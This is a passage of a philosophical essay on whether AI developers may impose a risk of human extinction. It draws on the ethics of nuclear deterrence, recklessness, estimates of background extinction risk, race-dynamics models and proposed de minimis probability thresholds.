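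John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez concluded in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that deterrence is unjustifiable. They argued that killing the innocent is always wrong and that deterrence requires a government to be willing to do it if the enemy attacks. Grisez had already denied that this condition makes any moral difference. On this view, a terrorist who will set off a bomb unless his demands are met has a murderer's will, even if he hopes that nobody dies. The civilian deaths would not be a side effect either, even if every missile were aimed at a military base. The threat frightens the enemy because millions would die, so their deaths are part of what the government has chosen.

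According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the three authors argued that even if a leader secretly resolved never to fire, the crews of missile submarines could not be bluffing, because the system depends on their readiness to fire when ordered. They accepted that the West might fall under Soviet domination if it gave up its weapons, but thought it should give them up anyway.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argues that it may be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might create enough fallout to destroy the human race. Intentions usually matter because they lead to acts, but this one also deters the enemy, and if deterrence works, the country never retaliates. The country can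 want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

Kavka allows the intention to retaliate only in narrow circumstances. It must probably be necessary to prevent a grave injustice and must be very likely to succeed. The threatened harm must not be much greater than the harm it prevents, and the risk of actually committing the atrocity must be small. Even then, a rational and good person who knows that retaliation would be wrong can't sincerely intend it, so protecting everyone might require that person to become worse. Kavka compares a driver who risks killing someone by accident while speeding a patient to hospital with a mild young man who joins a violent gang and risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. A leader who learns to be willing to retaliate takes the same kind of risk as the young man.

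McMahan (1985) argues in *Deterrence and Deontology* that this debate concentrates too much on intention. In his example, two countries face a nuclear enemy. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders think that intention would be wrong, so they refuse to decide. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack, and under the pressure of an attack they might retaliate after all. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to commit mass killing, even though only Sinceria has the forbidden intention.

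McMahan also imagines a president who alone can release the weapons, would never do so, and could almost certainly prevent an attack by bluffing. The president's officers would sincerely intend to fire if ordered. He thinks the president should bluff anyway, since there is no chance that the order will come. For McMahan, deterrence is wrong because it risks mass killing, but a bad enough alternative can outweigh that wrong. The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka about the paradox, but allowed in *Devil's Bargains* that forming the intention might still be wrong because it was too risky. Both positions require comparing dangers, which the absolutists had hoped to avoid.

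Whether a government intends the risk it creates by making a nuclear threat depends on how the threat works. A bluff works as long as the enemy believes it, so any remaining danger is a side effect. But as McMahan points out, a threat of limited nuclear strikes is often credible only because such strikes might escalate. In that case the danger of escalation deters the enemy, so the government intends the danger, though not the deaths.

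Intending a risk of death is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who operates on a dying patient to replace near-certain death with a smaller chance of it. The risky operation is the surgeon's chosen means, so double effect cannot explain why it is permissible. A better explanation is that the patient benefits from the lower risk and has usually agreed to the operation. The threat of nuclear retaliation puts civilians in an enemy city at risk to influence their government, which is much harder to justify.

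### Danger as leverage and extinction as a goal

An AI developer could use danger in a similar way. Suppose the laboratory announces that it will build its one-in-ten system unless its rivals agree to stop their own projects. If it carried out this threat, it would not be trying to kill anyone, and it would be glad if the system turned out to be safe. But it can't call the risk a regrettable side effect, because the threat works only if its rivals fear the system. It also has a reason to keep *p* high, which conflicts with the duty to reduce foreseen harm.

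Kavka's defence of deterrence would rarely apply to this laboratory. The laboratory could threaten a chance of extinction only to prevent something comparably terrible, such as a rival's even more dangerous project, and not to win a larger market or a national lead. The threat would also have to be very likely to work. If its rivals responded by working faster, the laboratory would have increased the danger and would have to build the system or admit that it was bluffing.

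Other developers might welcome humanity's replacement by AI. Welcoming an outcome is different from intending it, just as a nephew who looks forward to an inheritance may still do everything he can to keep his aunt alive. A developer's choices are better evidence of intent than their feelings. A developer who rejects a safeguard because it would keep humans in charge is working towards replacement, but one who adopts every safeguard is not, even if they would welcome replacement if all the safeguards failed.

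Double effect does not excuse a developer who intends everyone's death, whatever the value of *p*. Even at one in a billion, this would be attempted mass murder. The case is less clear if the developer hopes that people will freely stop having children and leave the world to machines. This plan involves no killing, so an opponent would need to appeal to something like Jonas's unproven duty to keep humanity in existence. Huemer's difficulty also applies here, because the plan might turn out to require force, and an absolutist would have to say whether, for example, a 5% chance of that is too high.

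### Recklessness

Not intending harm is a weak excuse in ordinary life. A drunk driver does not intend to hit anyone, but most people would blame the driver even if everyone got home safely. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a guide for state legislatures, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Under the code, a reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. Recklessly putting others in danger of death is also an offence, even if no harm follows.

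In 1867 Irish republicans blew a hole in the wall of Clerkenwell prison in London to free a comrade, and the explosion killed twelve people. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* treats the case of Michael Barrett, one of the accused, as another in which a person could be certain of causing death without intending it, though the court still convicted him of murder.

Critics of deterrence condemn a murderous intention even if nobody ever acts on it. *Intention in Action* explains that the criminal law, by contrast, does not punish an intention until the person begins to act on it. But the law can punish someone who acts recklessly without intending any harm.

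A laboratory that believes *p* is one in ten, and builds anyway, is consciously running a substantial risk. It is reckless unless the benefits justify that risk. Even a tiny risk can be reckless if nothing justifies it, as when someone fires a gun at a stranger for fun, knowing that only one of its million chambers is loaded. The laboratory's good intentions may save its directors from a charge of attempted murder, but they do not show that the project is justified. Refusing to estimate *p* would not excuse the directors, because people who avoid learning how dangerous their work is are also to blame.

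### Whether intention affects permissibility at all

Some philosophers think that intentions never determine whether an act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a weapons factory and a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend. The pilot needs to know what destroying the factory would achieve and how many children would die, and he can't learn that by examining his motives.

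T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) offers an explanation of why intentions nevertheless seem so important. On his account, a bad intention shows what is wrong with how a person decided, but it does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Markoc, whose doctoral thesis was inspired by Scanlon's book, thinks the strongest evidence for this view is that attempts to prove intentions relevant have failed.

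There is also some evidence that people's moral judgments influence what they consider intentional. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he does not care that it will harm the environment. Of the participants, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman was equally indifferent, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Whether people oppose or admire a laboratory may likewise bias their judgment of whether it intends the danger. This is a good reason to distrust a verdict that depends on the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm, though it doesn't prove that the distinction is unreal.

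Defenders of double effect can still point to the two bombers, whose acts seem morally different even though their bombs kill equally many people. But the dispute makes very little difference to a well-meaning laboratory, because both Thomson and a believer in double effect would ask whether the benefits justify the risk. They disagree if two laboratories build identical systems with a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, one hoping to cure diseases and the other hoping to kill everyone. A believer in double effect could permit the first project and forbid the second, while Thomson would have to permit both or neither. A regulator would hardly ever face that choice, because a developer who wants people dead is likely to skip tests, hide faults and ignore warnings. A regulator who knew of that intention should therefore assign the second laboratory a higher *p*.

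## Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of not acting

A well-meaning laboratory still has to justify the danger it creates. It may answer that refusing to build its system is also dangerous, because humanity might die in a nuclear war or an engineered plague that the system could have prevented. If so, every option carries some risk of extinction.

### Why no option is free of risk

Since even crossing a street carries some minute risk of catastrophe, Häggström would not worry about an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Nor would he object if the taxi driver suggested a manoeuvre with the same chance of a fatal crash. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle can be extended into a general argument against a ban on all risk:

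1. Every option, including doing nothing, leaves some chance of human extinction.
2. If any such chance makes an option impermissible, every option is impermissible.
3. At least one option must be permissible.
4. Some chance of extinction is therefore permissible.

Some philosophers reject the third step because they believe in tragic dilemmas, where a person does wrong whatever they choose. But a person in such a dilemma still has to compare risks to pick the least bad option. The argument therefore succeeds, but it shows very little. The laboratory's risk of one in a billion is 10²¹ times as large as the pedestrian's risk of 10⁻³⁰, so someone could accept the pedestrian's risk and still reject the laboratory's.

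Decker concludes that people who argue about which numbers to believe have already accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. This doesn't follow, because a surgeon who would never operate without consent can still care whether an operation has a 1% or a 50% chance of killing the patient.

An absolutist can also reject the second step. The absolutist view forbids imposing a chance of extinction, and a laboratory that refuses to build only allows existing dangers to continue. Refusing is therefore always permissible, so the rule does not forbid every option.

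This defence works less well for the pedestrian, because crossing is an act. The laboratory's staff would also do other things if the project closed, such as driving to new jobs or working with viruses. To permit these activities, the absolutist has to judge an act by whether it raises the total risk of extinction. That test would also permit an act that creates a new danger but lowers the total risk.

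Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 10% chance of killing everyone. A mission to deflect it would cut that chance to 1%, but the nuclear device on board has a one in ten thousand chance of causing extinction by itself. An absolutist who refuses to impose any risk of extinction would have to leave the asteroid alone, which very few people would accept.

The absolutist might allow the mission because it deals with an existing danger, and still forbid the laboratory to introduce a new one, but the nuclear device is a new danger too. New dangers also become existing ones, as nuclear weapons did: they were new in 1945 and have been part of the background risk for decades. If only new kinds of danger were forbidden, the second laboratory to build a frontier system could say that the first had already introduced the danger.

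These distinctions are still a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. People who impose one danger to remove another should have strong evidence that the second danger is real and that their plan would reduce it. Jonas similarly allowed leaders to take great risks only to avert the worst evils.

### How large the background risk is

The best evidence about natural dangers is that humans are still here. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact instead of listing every possible asteroid, volcano and disease. It assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*), and examines which rates fit how long humans have survived.

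*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving would be about one in ten, so the rate is probably below that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

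One objection is that if humans had died out early, nobody would be here to do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. They found that if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that became capable of science would mostly have done so quickly, and would have a short history. Our long history is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate. In their simplest model, correcting for this survivor bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The objection succeeds only if it was almost impossible to become capable of science early. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

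Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. The record also can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

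Estimates of human-made risk rely much more on judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one model in which a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine, but they think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change appears very low, but other researchers argue that its worst possible outcomes have been studied too little. One pair of researchers called the chance of extinction from engineered diseases "extremely low", while Ord put the risk at one in thirty over the coming century.

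In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the century at one in six, including one in ten from AI. That leaves roughly 7% for all other causes, although some of those catastrophes would leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that critics find Ord's figures for climate change and engineered diseases too high, and that all such estimates involve some guesswork.

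A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced much lower figures. Its participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. These totals include the risk from AI. For extinction caused by nuclear war, the experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. For engineered diseases, the medians were 1% and 0.01%.

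The participants' record so far does not show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting the next three years accurately is also weak evidence that someone can forecast human extinction, which has never happened.

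### When building lowers the total risk

Suppose the laboratory cares only about keeping the total probability of extinction as low as possible, leaving aside cures, wealth and every other benefit. Let *q* be the risk over the next century if it does not build, and *s* the risk that remains over the century if it builds successfully. Building then carries a total risk of *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*, because humanity must survive the system first and the remaining dangers afterwards. This total is lower than *q* when

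*p* < (*q* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

If the risk is 10% without the system and 1% after a success, the limit on *p* is 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%. The laboratory should build if *p* is one in a billion or one in ten thousand, but not if it is one in ten. A person whose only aim is to prevent extinction can therefore be required to take a large risk of causing it. At *p* = 5%, for example, building would reduce the total risk from 10% to just under 6%.

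The result depends heavily on *q*. In each row of the table, the highest acceptable *p* equals *q*, on the generous assumption that a successful system would remove all the background risk.

| Background risk, leaving out AI | Estimate of *q* | Highest *p* at which building lowers the total |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, from the record of the genus *Homo* | below 0.01% a century | below about one in 8,700 |
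| Nuclear war and engineered diseases, superforecasters | about 0.08% by 2100 | about one in 1,200 |
| Nuclear war and engineered diseases, experts | about 1.5% by 2100 | about one in 65 |
| All existential risks except AI, Ord | about 7% a century | about one in 15 |

None of these estimates would justify a one-in-ten risk. The estimates of human-made danger would easily justify a one-in-ten-thousand risk, but natural dangers alone cannot, because the natural rate is probably below the limit in the first row. A one-in-a-billion risk would be easily justified if the system removed even a small part of the danger from nuclear war or disease.

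A system that can design vaccines may also help someone design a virus, and one that detects missile launches may make a government more willing to strike first. If the system would increase the background risk to humanity, no *p* is low enough to justify building it. A laboratory that cites the background risk to justify building the system therefore has to explain how the system would reduce particular dangers and who would use it for that purpose. It also has to compare the system with safer methods, such as arms control and better disease monitoring.

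The highest acceptable *p* also depends on the period considered, because the laboratory would impose *p* at once but the protection would arrive gradually. With the same yearly dangers as in the 10% and 1% example, the highest acceptable *p* over a decade is only about 0.95%. Someone who looks a century ahead will therefore tolerate about ten times as much risk as someone who looks a decade ahead, even if they agree about every danger.

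### Adding the option of waiting

The laboratory could build the system now, never build it, or spend some years making it safer and build it later. Damon Binder developed a simple model of this choice, in which waiting reduces *p* but leaves humanity exposed to the background risk for longer.

Let *b* be the background risk per year, and suppose it falls to zero after a success. Let *r* be the rate per year at which safety research shrinks *p*. Waiting one more year lowers *p* by about *rp*. It also brings a chance *b* that humanity dies first, which makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *b*(1 − *p*). The laboratory should wait while the gain exceeds the cost and launch when the two are equal. This happens at

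*p* = *b*/(*b* + *r*).

If *b* is 0.1% and *r* is 5%, the best time to launch is when *p* reaches about 2%. A laboratory whose *p* starts at 10% should therefore wait about 33 years. Launching at once would give humanity a 90% chance of survival, waiting 33 years about 95%, and waiting a century about 90% again. Missing the best date by ten years in either direction lowers the chance of survival by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the timing need not be exact.

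| Background risk *b*, per year | Rate *r* at which *p* shrinks, per year | Launch when *p* reaches | Wait if *p* starts at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 33 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 10 years |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | none |
| one in 870,000 | 5% | one in 43,500 | 168 years |

If the background risk is higher, the laboratory should launch earlier and at a higher *p*. If safety research is faster, it should wait for a lower *p*, though it may reach it sooner. The starting value of *p* affects only how long the laboratory should wait. At the natural background rate in the last row, even a laboratory that starts at one in ten thousand should wait about 29 years, but one that starts at one in a billion should launch immediately.

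Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Much of this result comes from assuming that success ends all other risk forever and that nothing else can reduce *b*. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk every year without end, it will certainly die out eventually, so any chance of permanent safety is better than waiting forever. The model therefore implies that a laboratory stuck at *p* = 90% should launch, although humanity would otherwise last about a thousand years on average. Anyone who cares when extinction happens, not only whether it happens, has good reason to reject that advice. If success only halved the background risk, a laboratory trying to maximise humanity's expected lifespan should wait until *p* fell to about 1%.

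The steady rate *r* is another simplification, because time alone does not make a system safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should pause to learn. An early pause protects more of the later development, but lessons from weak models may be less useful for stronger ones. Stronger models can also make safety research more productive, but a developer that waits for them runs the earlier risks without the extra knowledge. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer with a 12-month lead pauses for the whole year and moves its research computing to safety, and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If *p* also shrank 2.16 times as fast as the usual 5% a year, the pause would reduce it from 10% to about 9%, which is worthwhile but still far above 2%.

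Binder also notes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war might use that figure in the formula instead of the chance of human extinction. It would then accept a 17% risk of killing everyone, even if humanity would do better to wait.

### The claim that someone else will build it

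AI developers often have a different background risk in mind, the danger from other developers. If a careless rival will build a similar system anyway, a careful laboratory may reduce the total risk by building one first. Häggström lists this among the likely reasons AI companies continue despite knowing the danger, but warns that explaining their behavior this way does not necessarily excuse it.

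The argument replaces one baseline with another. Compared with a world where nobody builds, the laboratory adds its own *p*. Compared with a world where a rival builds, it may add or remove risk, depending on what the rival does in response. Suppose the laboratory's system has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the rival's has a 20% chance:

- If the rival will build only if the laboratory does not, building cuts the total risk from 20% to 10%.
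- If the rival will build in either case, and a successful first system gives no protection against the second, building raises the total from 20% to 28%.
- If the rival is 90% likely to build when the laboratory refuses, and 50% likely when it goes ahead, building raises the total from 18% to 19%.

A laboratory can make the world less safe by building a system, even if it is right that the system is half as dangerous as a rival's. To justify building on the grounds that the rival would build something worse, the laboratory has to show that the rival would probably go ahead, that the rival's system would be more dangerous, and that building first would stop the rival or protect people from its system. The laboratory's supposed advantage also depends on how long the rival would take. If the laboratory's system carries a 10% risk of extinction and the rival's would carry a 20% risk if built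 today, the difference is 10 percentage points. But if the rival is ten years behind and its risk falls by a twentieth each year, refusing to build leaves humanity with a risk of about 12%, and most of that difference disappears.

If a government were about to launch a system that was almost certain to kill everyone, and a safer system could reliably prevent it, building the safer system might be the best option left. Some people would still refuse to build it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought it mattered that the work would be George's own, even if his refusal saved nobody. That is a good reason for one employee to stay out of the project, but it is less persuasive as a reason to let everyone die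 when building a safer system would probably have saved them.

A bigger problem arises when every developer reasons in the same way. Suppose five laboratories can each build a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, and each builds because it expects the other four to. All five predictions come true, but only because all five laboratories act on them. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes extinction is about 41%. If all five refused, these systems would pose no risk. Häggström compares this behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

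The history of the AI industry suggests that this danger is real. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit everyone. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to the launch of Anthropic and then xAI. Each new company could claim it would be safer than earlier ones, but it also gave the others another rival to cite as a reason to continue.

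### A race in which the disaster is shared

It is natural to think that a sufficiently terrible risk would make rivals hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to show how this can fail. In the model, two developers race to launch a system worth *V* if it is safe. Launching costs *I*, the system is safe with probability π, and an unsafe system costs each developer *D*, whoever launched it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

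- for the developer that launches first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the developer that comes second, −(1 − π)*D*

A developer prefers to be first when the first payoff is larger. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs and cancels, so the developer launches as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π. But launching has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because developers there rush to launch even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had launched.

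Suppose *I* is 1, π is 90% and *D* is 100. A developer will race for a system worth just over 1.1, although launching makes sense only if the system is worth more than about 12. If disaster becomes ten times worse, the threshold for launching rises to about 112, but the threshold for racing stays the same. Even 112 is too low for the two developers combined, because it counts only one developer's loss. The model also leaves out the rest of humanity.

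Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike can preserve the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AI race, a developer that waits is assumed to face the same disaster when its rival launches.

The disaster term cancels only because the model assumes that waiting has no effect on the chance of disaster. If refusing might persuade the rival to stop, or give both sides more time for safety research, the second payoff would include a smaller risk and *D* would affect the comparison again. In a 2025 paper for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the decision before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so a developer should expect its rival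 to speed up. The dispute is therefore partly a factual one about what rivals would do if one developer stopped.

Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have an even stronger incentive to race. In the same example, suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Launching first then seems to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 to a developer that would lose 100 in a disaster. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Since it is larger than the launch cost of 1, the developer would rather launch a worthless system than let its rival go first. The premium grows with *D*, so the developers who fear extinction most may race hardest. If one developer really is safer, its launch may help, but two rivals can each believe they are the safer one even though at most one of them is right.

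### Whether rivals are really racing

The argument from rivals is often about China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that people and companies associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They also note that the American government has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. China might still be racing in secret. But if it is not, American developers who speed up because they expect a race could give China a reason to start one.

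The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could spend part of its lead on safety. This is a better argument than saying that someone else will build the system, because it includes a plan for reducing *p*. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires China not to attack as it falls behind, and American leaders to slow down once they are ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares much whether superintelligence would be safe. The size of the lead also matters, because if *p* shrinks by 5% a year, spending a two-year lead on safety lowers it only from 10% to about 9%.

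A race may also leave the decision to whoever worries least. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers honestly estimate the danger of the same system and any of them can launch it, the one with the lowest estimate will probably launch first, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. A careful laboratory cannot remove this danger through its own caution, but it could reduce it by helping to make an agreement that also binds the least careful developer.

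An October 2026 Lancet study named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as possible causes of human extinction by 2100 (Euronews, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says*, 2026). The likelihood of both remains low (Common Dreams, *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, 2026). A laboratory might argue that it needs powerful AI to defend people against such attacks. But if attackers would use the laboratory's own system, or a stolen copy, those attacks should count as a risk of building it, not as part of the background risk.

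A laboratory that builds a dangerous technology only because its rivals would otherwise build it should be willing to stop if they verifiably stop too. If it refuses such an agreement, or lobbies against one, it is helping to keep its rivals building, so it can no longer justify its own risk by comparing it with theirs. It then has to justify its probability of causing extinction, *p*, against a world in which nobody builds the technology.

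## Setting a probability low enough to tolerate

Many people who would stop the laboratory if the chance of extinction were one in ten would let it build at one in a billion, even if it had no rivals. Turning that attitude into a rule requires a threshold. Proposed thresholds range from one in fifty down to one in ten billion trillion, partly because they serve different purposes. Some set the level below which a decision-maker may ignore a risk, and leave open what to do about larger risks. Others set the level above which nobody may impose a risk at all.

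### Treating small chances as zero

The French naturalist Buffon proposed the best-known early de minimis limit in 1777. According to mortality tables, a man of fifty-six had slightly less than a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in the next 24 hours, and Buffon observed that such men do not worry about dying before tomorrow. He concluded that people may treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. His contemporary Condorcet, also using mortality tables, set the limit at one in 144,768.

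Buffon's man may be calm only because he can do little about the danger today. He would also be unwise to ignore it every day, since a daily risk of one in 10,000 comes to about 3.6% over a year. If humanity faced the same daily risk of extinction, it would probably die out within nineteen years.

Bradley Monton, who argued that nobody lives long enough to win the most improbable gambles, defends a limit 200 billion times lower than Buffon's in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). His own limit is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row, and he allows other people to choose differently. The laboratory could ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction under Buffon's rule but not under Monton's.

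The usual objection is that any such limit is arbitrary. With a limit of one in a billion, a laboratory whose risk of causing extinction is just above the limit has to count eight expected deaths, while one whose risk is just below it may count none. Monton answers that the limit is partly up to each person. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket, but much less satisfying when one person's limit determines what happens to everybody else.

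As with the poisoned pills, people can bring a risk under a limit by dividing it into pieces. Smith imagines someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of catching the disease in a particular quarter of a second averages one in 18,000, which is below Buffon's limit. A visitor who ignored the risk in every quarter-second would walk in without a mask. Smith's rule of ignoring only abnormal outcomes prevents this, because an infection needs no more explanation in one quarter-second than over the whole hour.

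The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that Smith's rule lets people ignore even the most severe dangers when they could easily remove them. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies with the example of a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to the nearer, cheaper shop passes some diplomatic buildings, so the shopper is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and set off a nuclear war. Nuclear war is so terrible that even this minute chance could outweigh the shorter trip and lower prices, but Smith thinks the shopper may sensibly ignore it.

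That seems right for the shopper, but a laboratory can study its system and add safeguards. Smith suggests that the ignored risks should break the tie when two options are otherwise equally good, so a laboratory would have to install a safeguard that cost nothing. If the safeguard cost one dollar, there would be no tie and the laboratory could leave it out. Lundgren and Stefánsson's objection therefore still applies to almost every real precaution.

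### Borrowing limits from engineering

The AI researcher Stuart Russell also derives a limit from the risks that regulators accept for smaller disasters in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He says that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples imply a current risk of about one in a thousand a year, well below the figures several AI executives have given.

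The nuclear industry has not met the target that Russell starts from. Five commercial reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. His limit for extinction is also surprisingly lenient, given how much worse extinction is than a meltdown. A 2005 United Nations report estimated that the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 people. Extinction would kill two million times as many, so scaling his starting figure in proportion to deaths would give a limit of about one in 20 trillion a year.

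Aviation gives a similar result. Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per hour of flight. If such a crash kills 200 people, the equivalent limit for eight billion deaths is about one in five trillion per year of continuous operation.

Physicists had described a particle collider as safe because its chance of destroying the Earth over ten years was below one in 50 million. With six billion people then alive, that bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asks whether the authorities would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and thinks they clearly would not have.

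Kent then borrows a British standard for radioactive waste, under which the yearly risk of killing about five people must not exceed one in a million. Scaling that limit by the number of deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for killing everyone. Kent also estimates that 10¹⁷ people could live during the Earth's remaining billion years, and counting them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He considers even these limits generous, because most experts on risk think a society should be more averse to one enormous loss than to many small ones with the same total.

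This scaling multiplies the deaths by a billion or more but leaves out the benefits, a weakness Kent partly concedes. Regulators, by contrast, set limits for reactors and airliners knowing that people want electricity and travel. Leaving out the benefits may be fair for a physics experiment, but a system that cured most diseases would also benefit billions of people, and a limit that accounted for this would be less strict.

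Some scientists would base the limit on natural risks. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might well wipe out humanity. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year, because people already live with a natural risk of that size. Kent replies that everyone now alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but nobody would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 people a year on the grounds that those deaths were few by comparison. People may also be able to reduce the natural risk, because they can track asteroids and try to deflect them.

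### Choosing a limit for oneself

According to Kent, the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have cancelled the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been higher than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would produce such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

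Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% is more than 6,000 times as high. In the original post, he attributes it mainly to curiosity and wonder. He wants to know what a far more capable system could reveal about quantum gravity or consciousness, though not if everyone would die immediately afterwards. He also distrusts confident campaigns against new technology. In his view, the activists who made nuclear power slow and expensive to build thought they were saving the world, but they pushed the world towards fossil fuels and a warmer climate.

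In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written the following month, Aaronson explains that the 2% was only the risk he would accept, though some readers took it as a forecast. He then forecasts a chance of around 2% that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, and about the same or a higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. Even before considering AI, he thought an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much more likely than 2%, so he favours going ahead with "extreme caution".

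This second argument compares the risk from AI with background risk, so it depends on guesses about how likely AI is to destroy humanity and how likely it is to save it. If the two are equally likely, the total risk stays the same and Aaronson can decide based on his curiosity. If AI is 2% likely to destroy humanity and 1% likely to save it, going ahead makes extinction more likely. Aaronson admits that such estimates may rest on "made-up numbers". One commenter thought the chance of doom could not reasonably be below 30%, in which case Aaronson would have to oppose the project under his own limit.

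The table shows the limits on one scale, with the number of deaths expected among eight billion people if the risk is exactly at each limit.

| Limit | Probability | Applies to | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2 × 10⁻² | one bargain | 160 million |
| Buffon's de minimis limit | 10⁻⁴ | one possibility | 800,000 |
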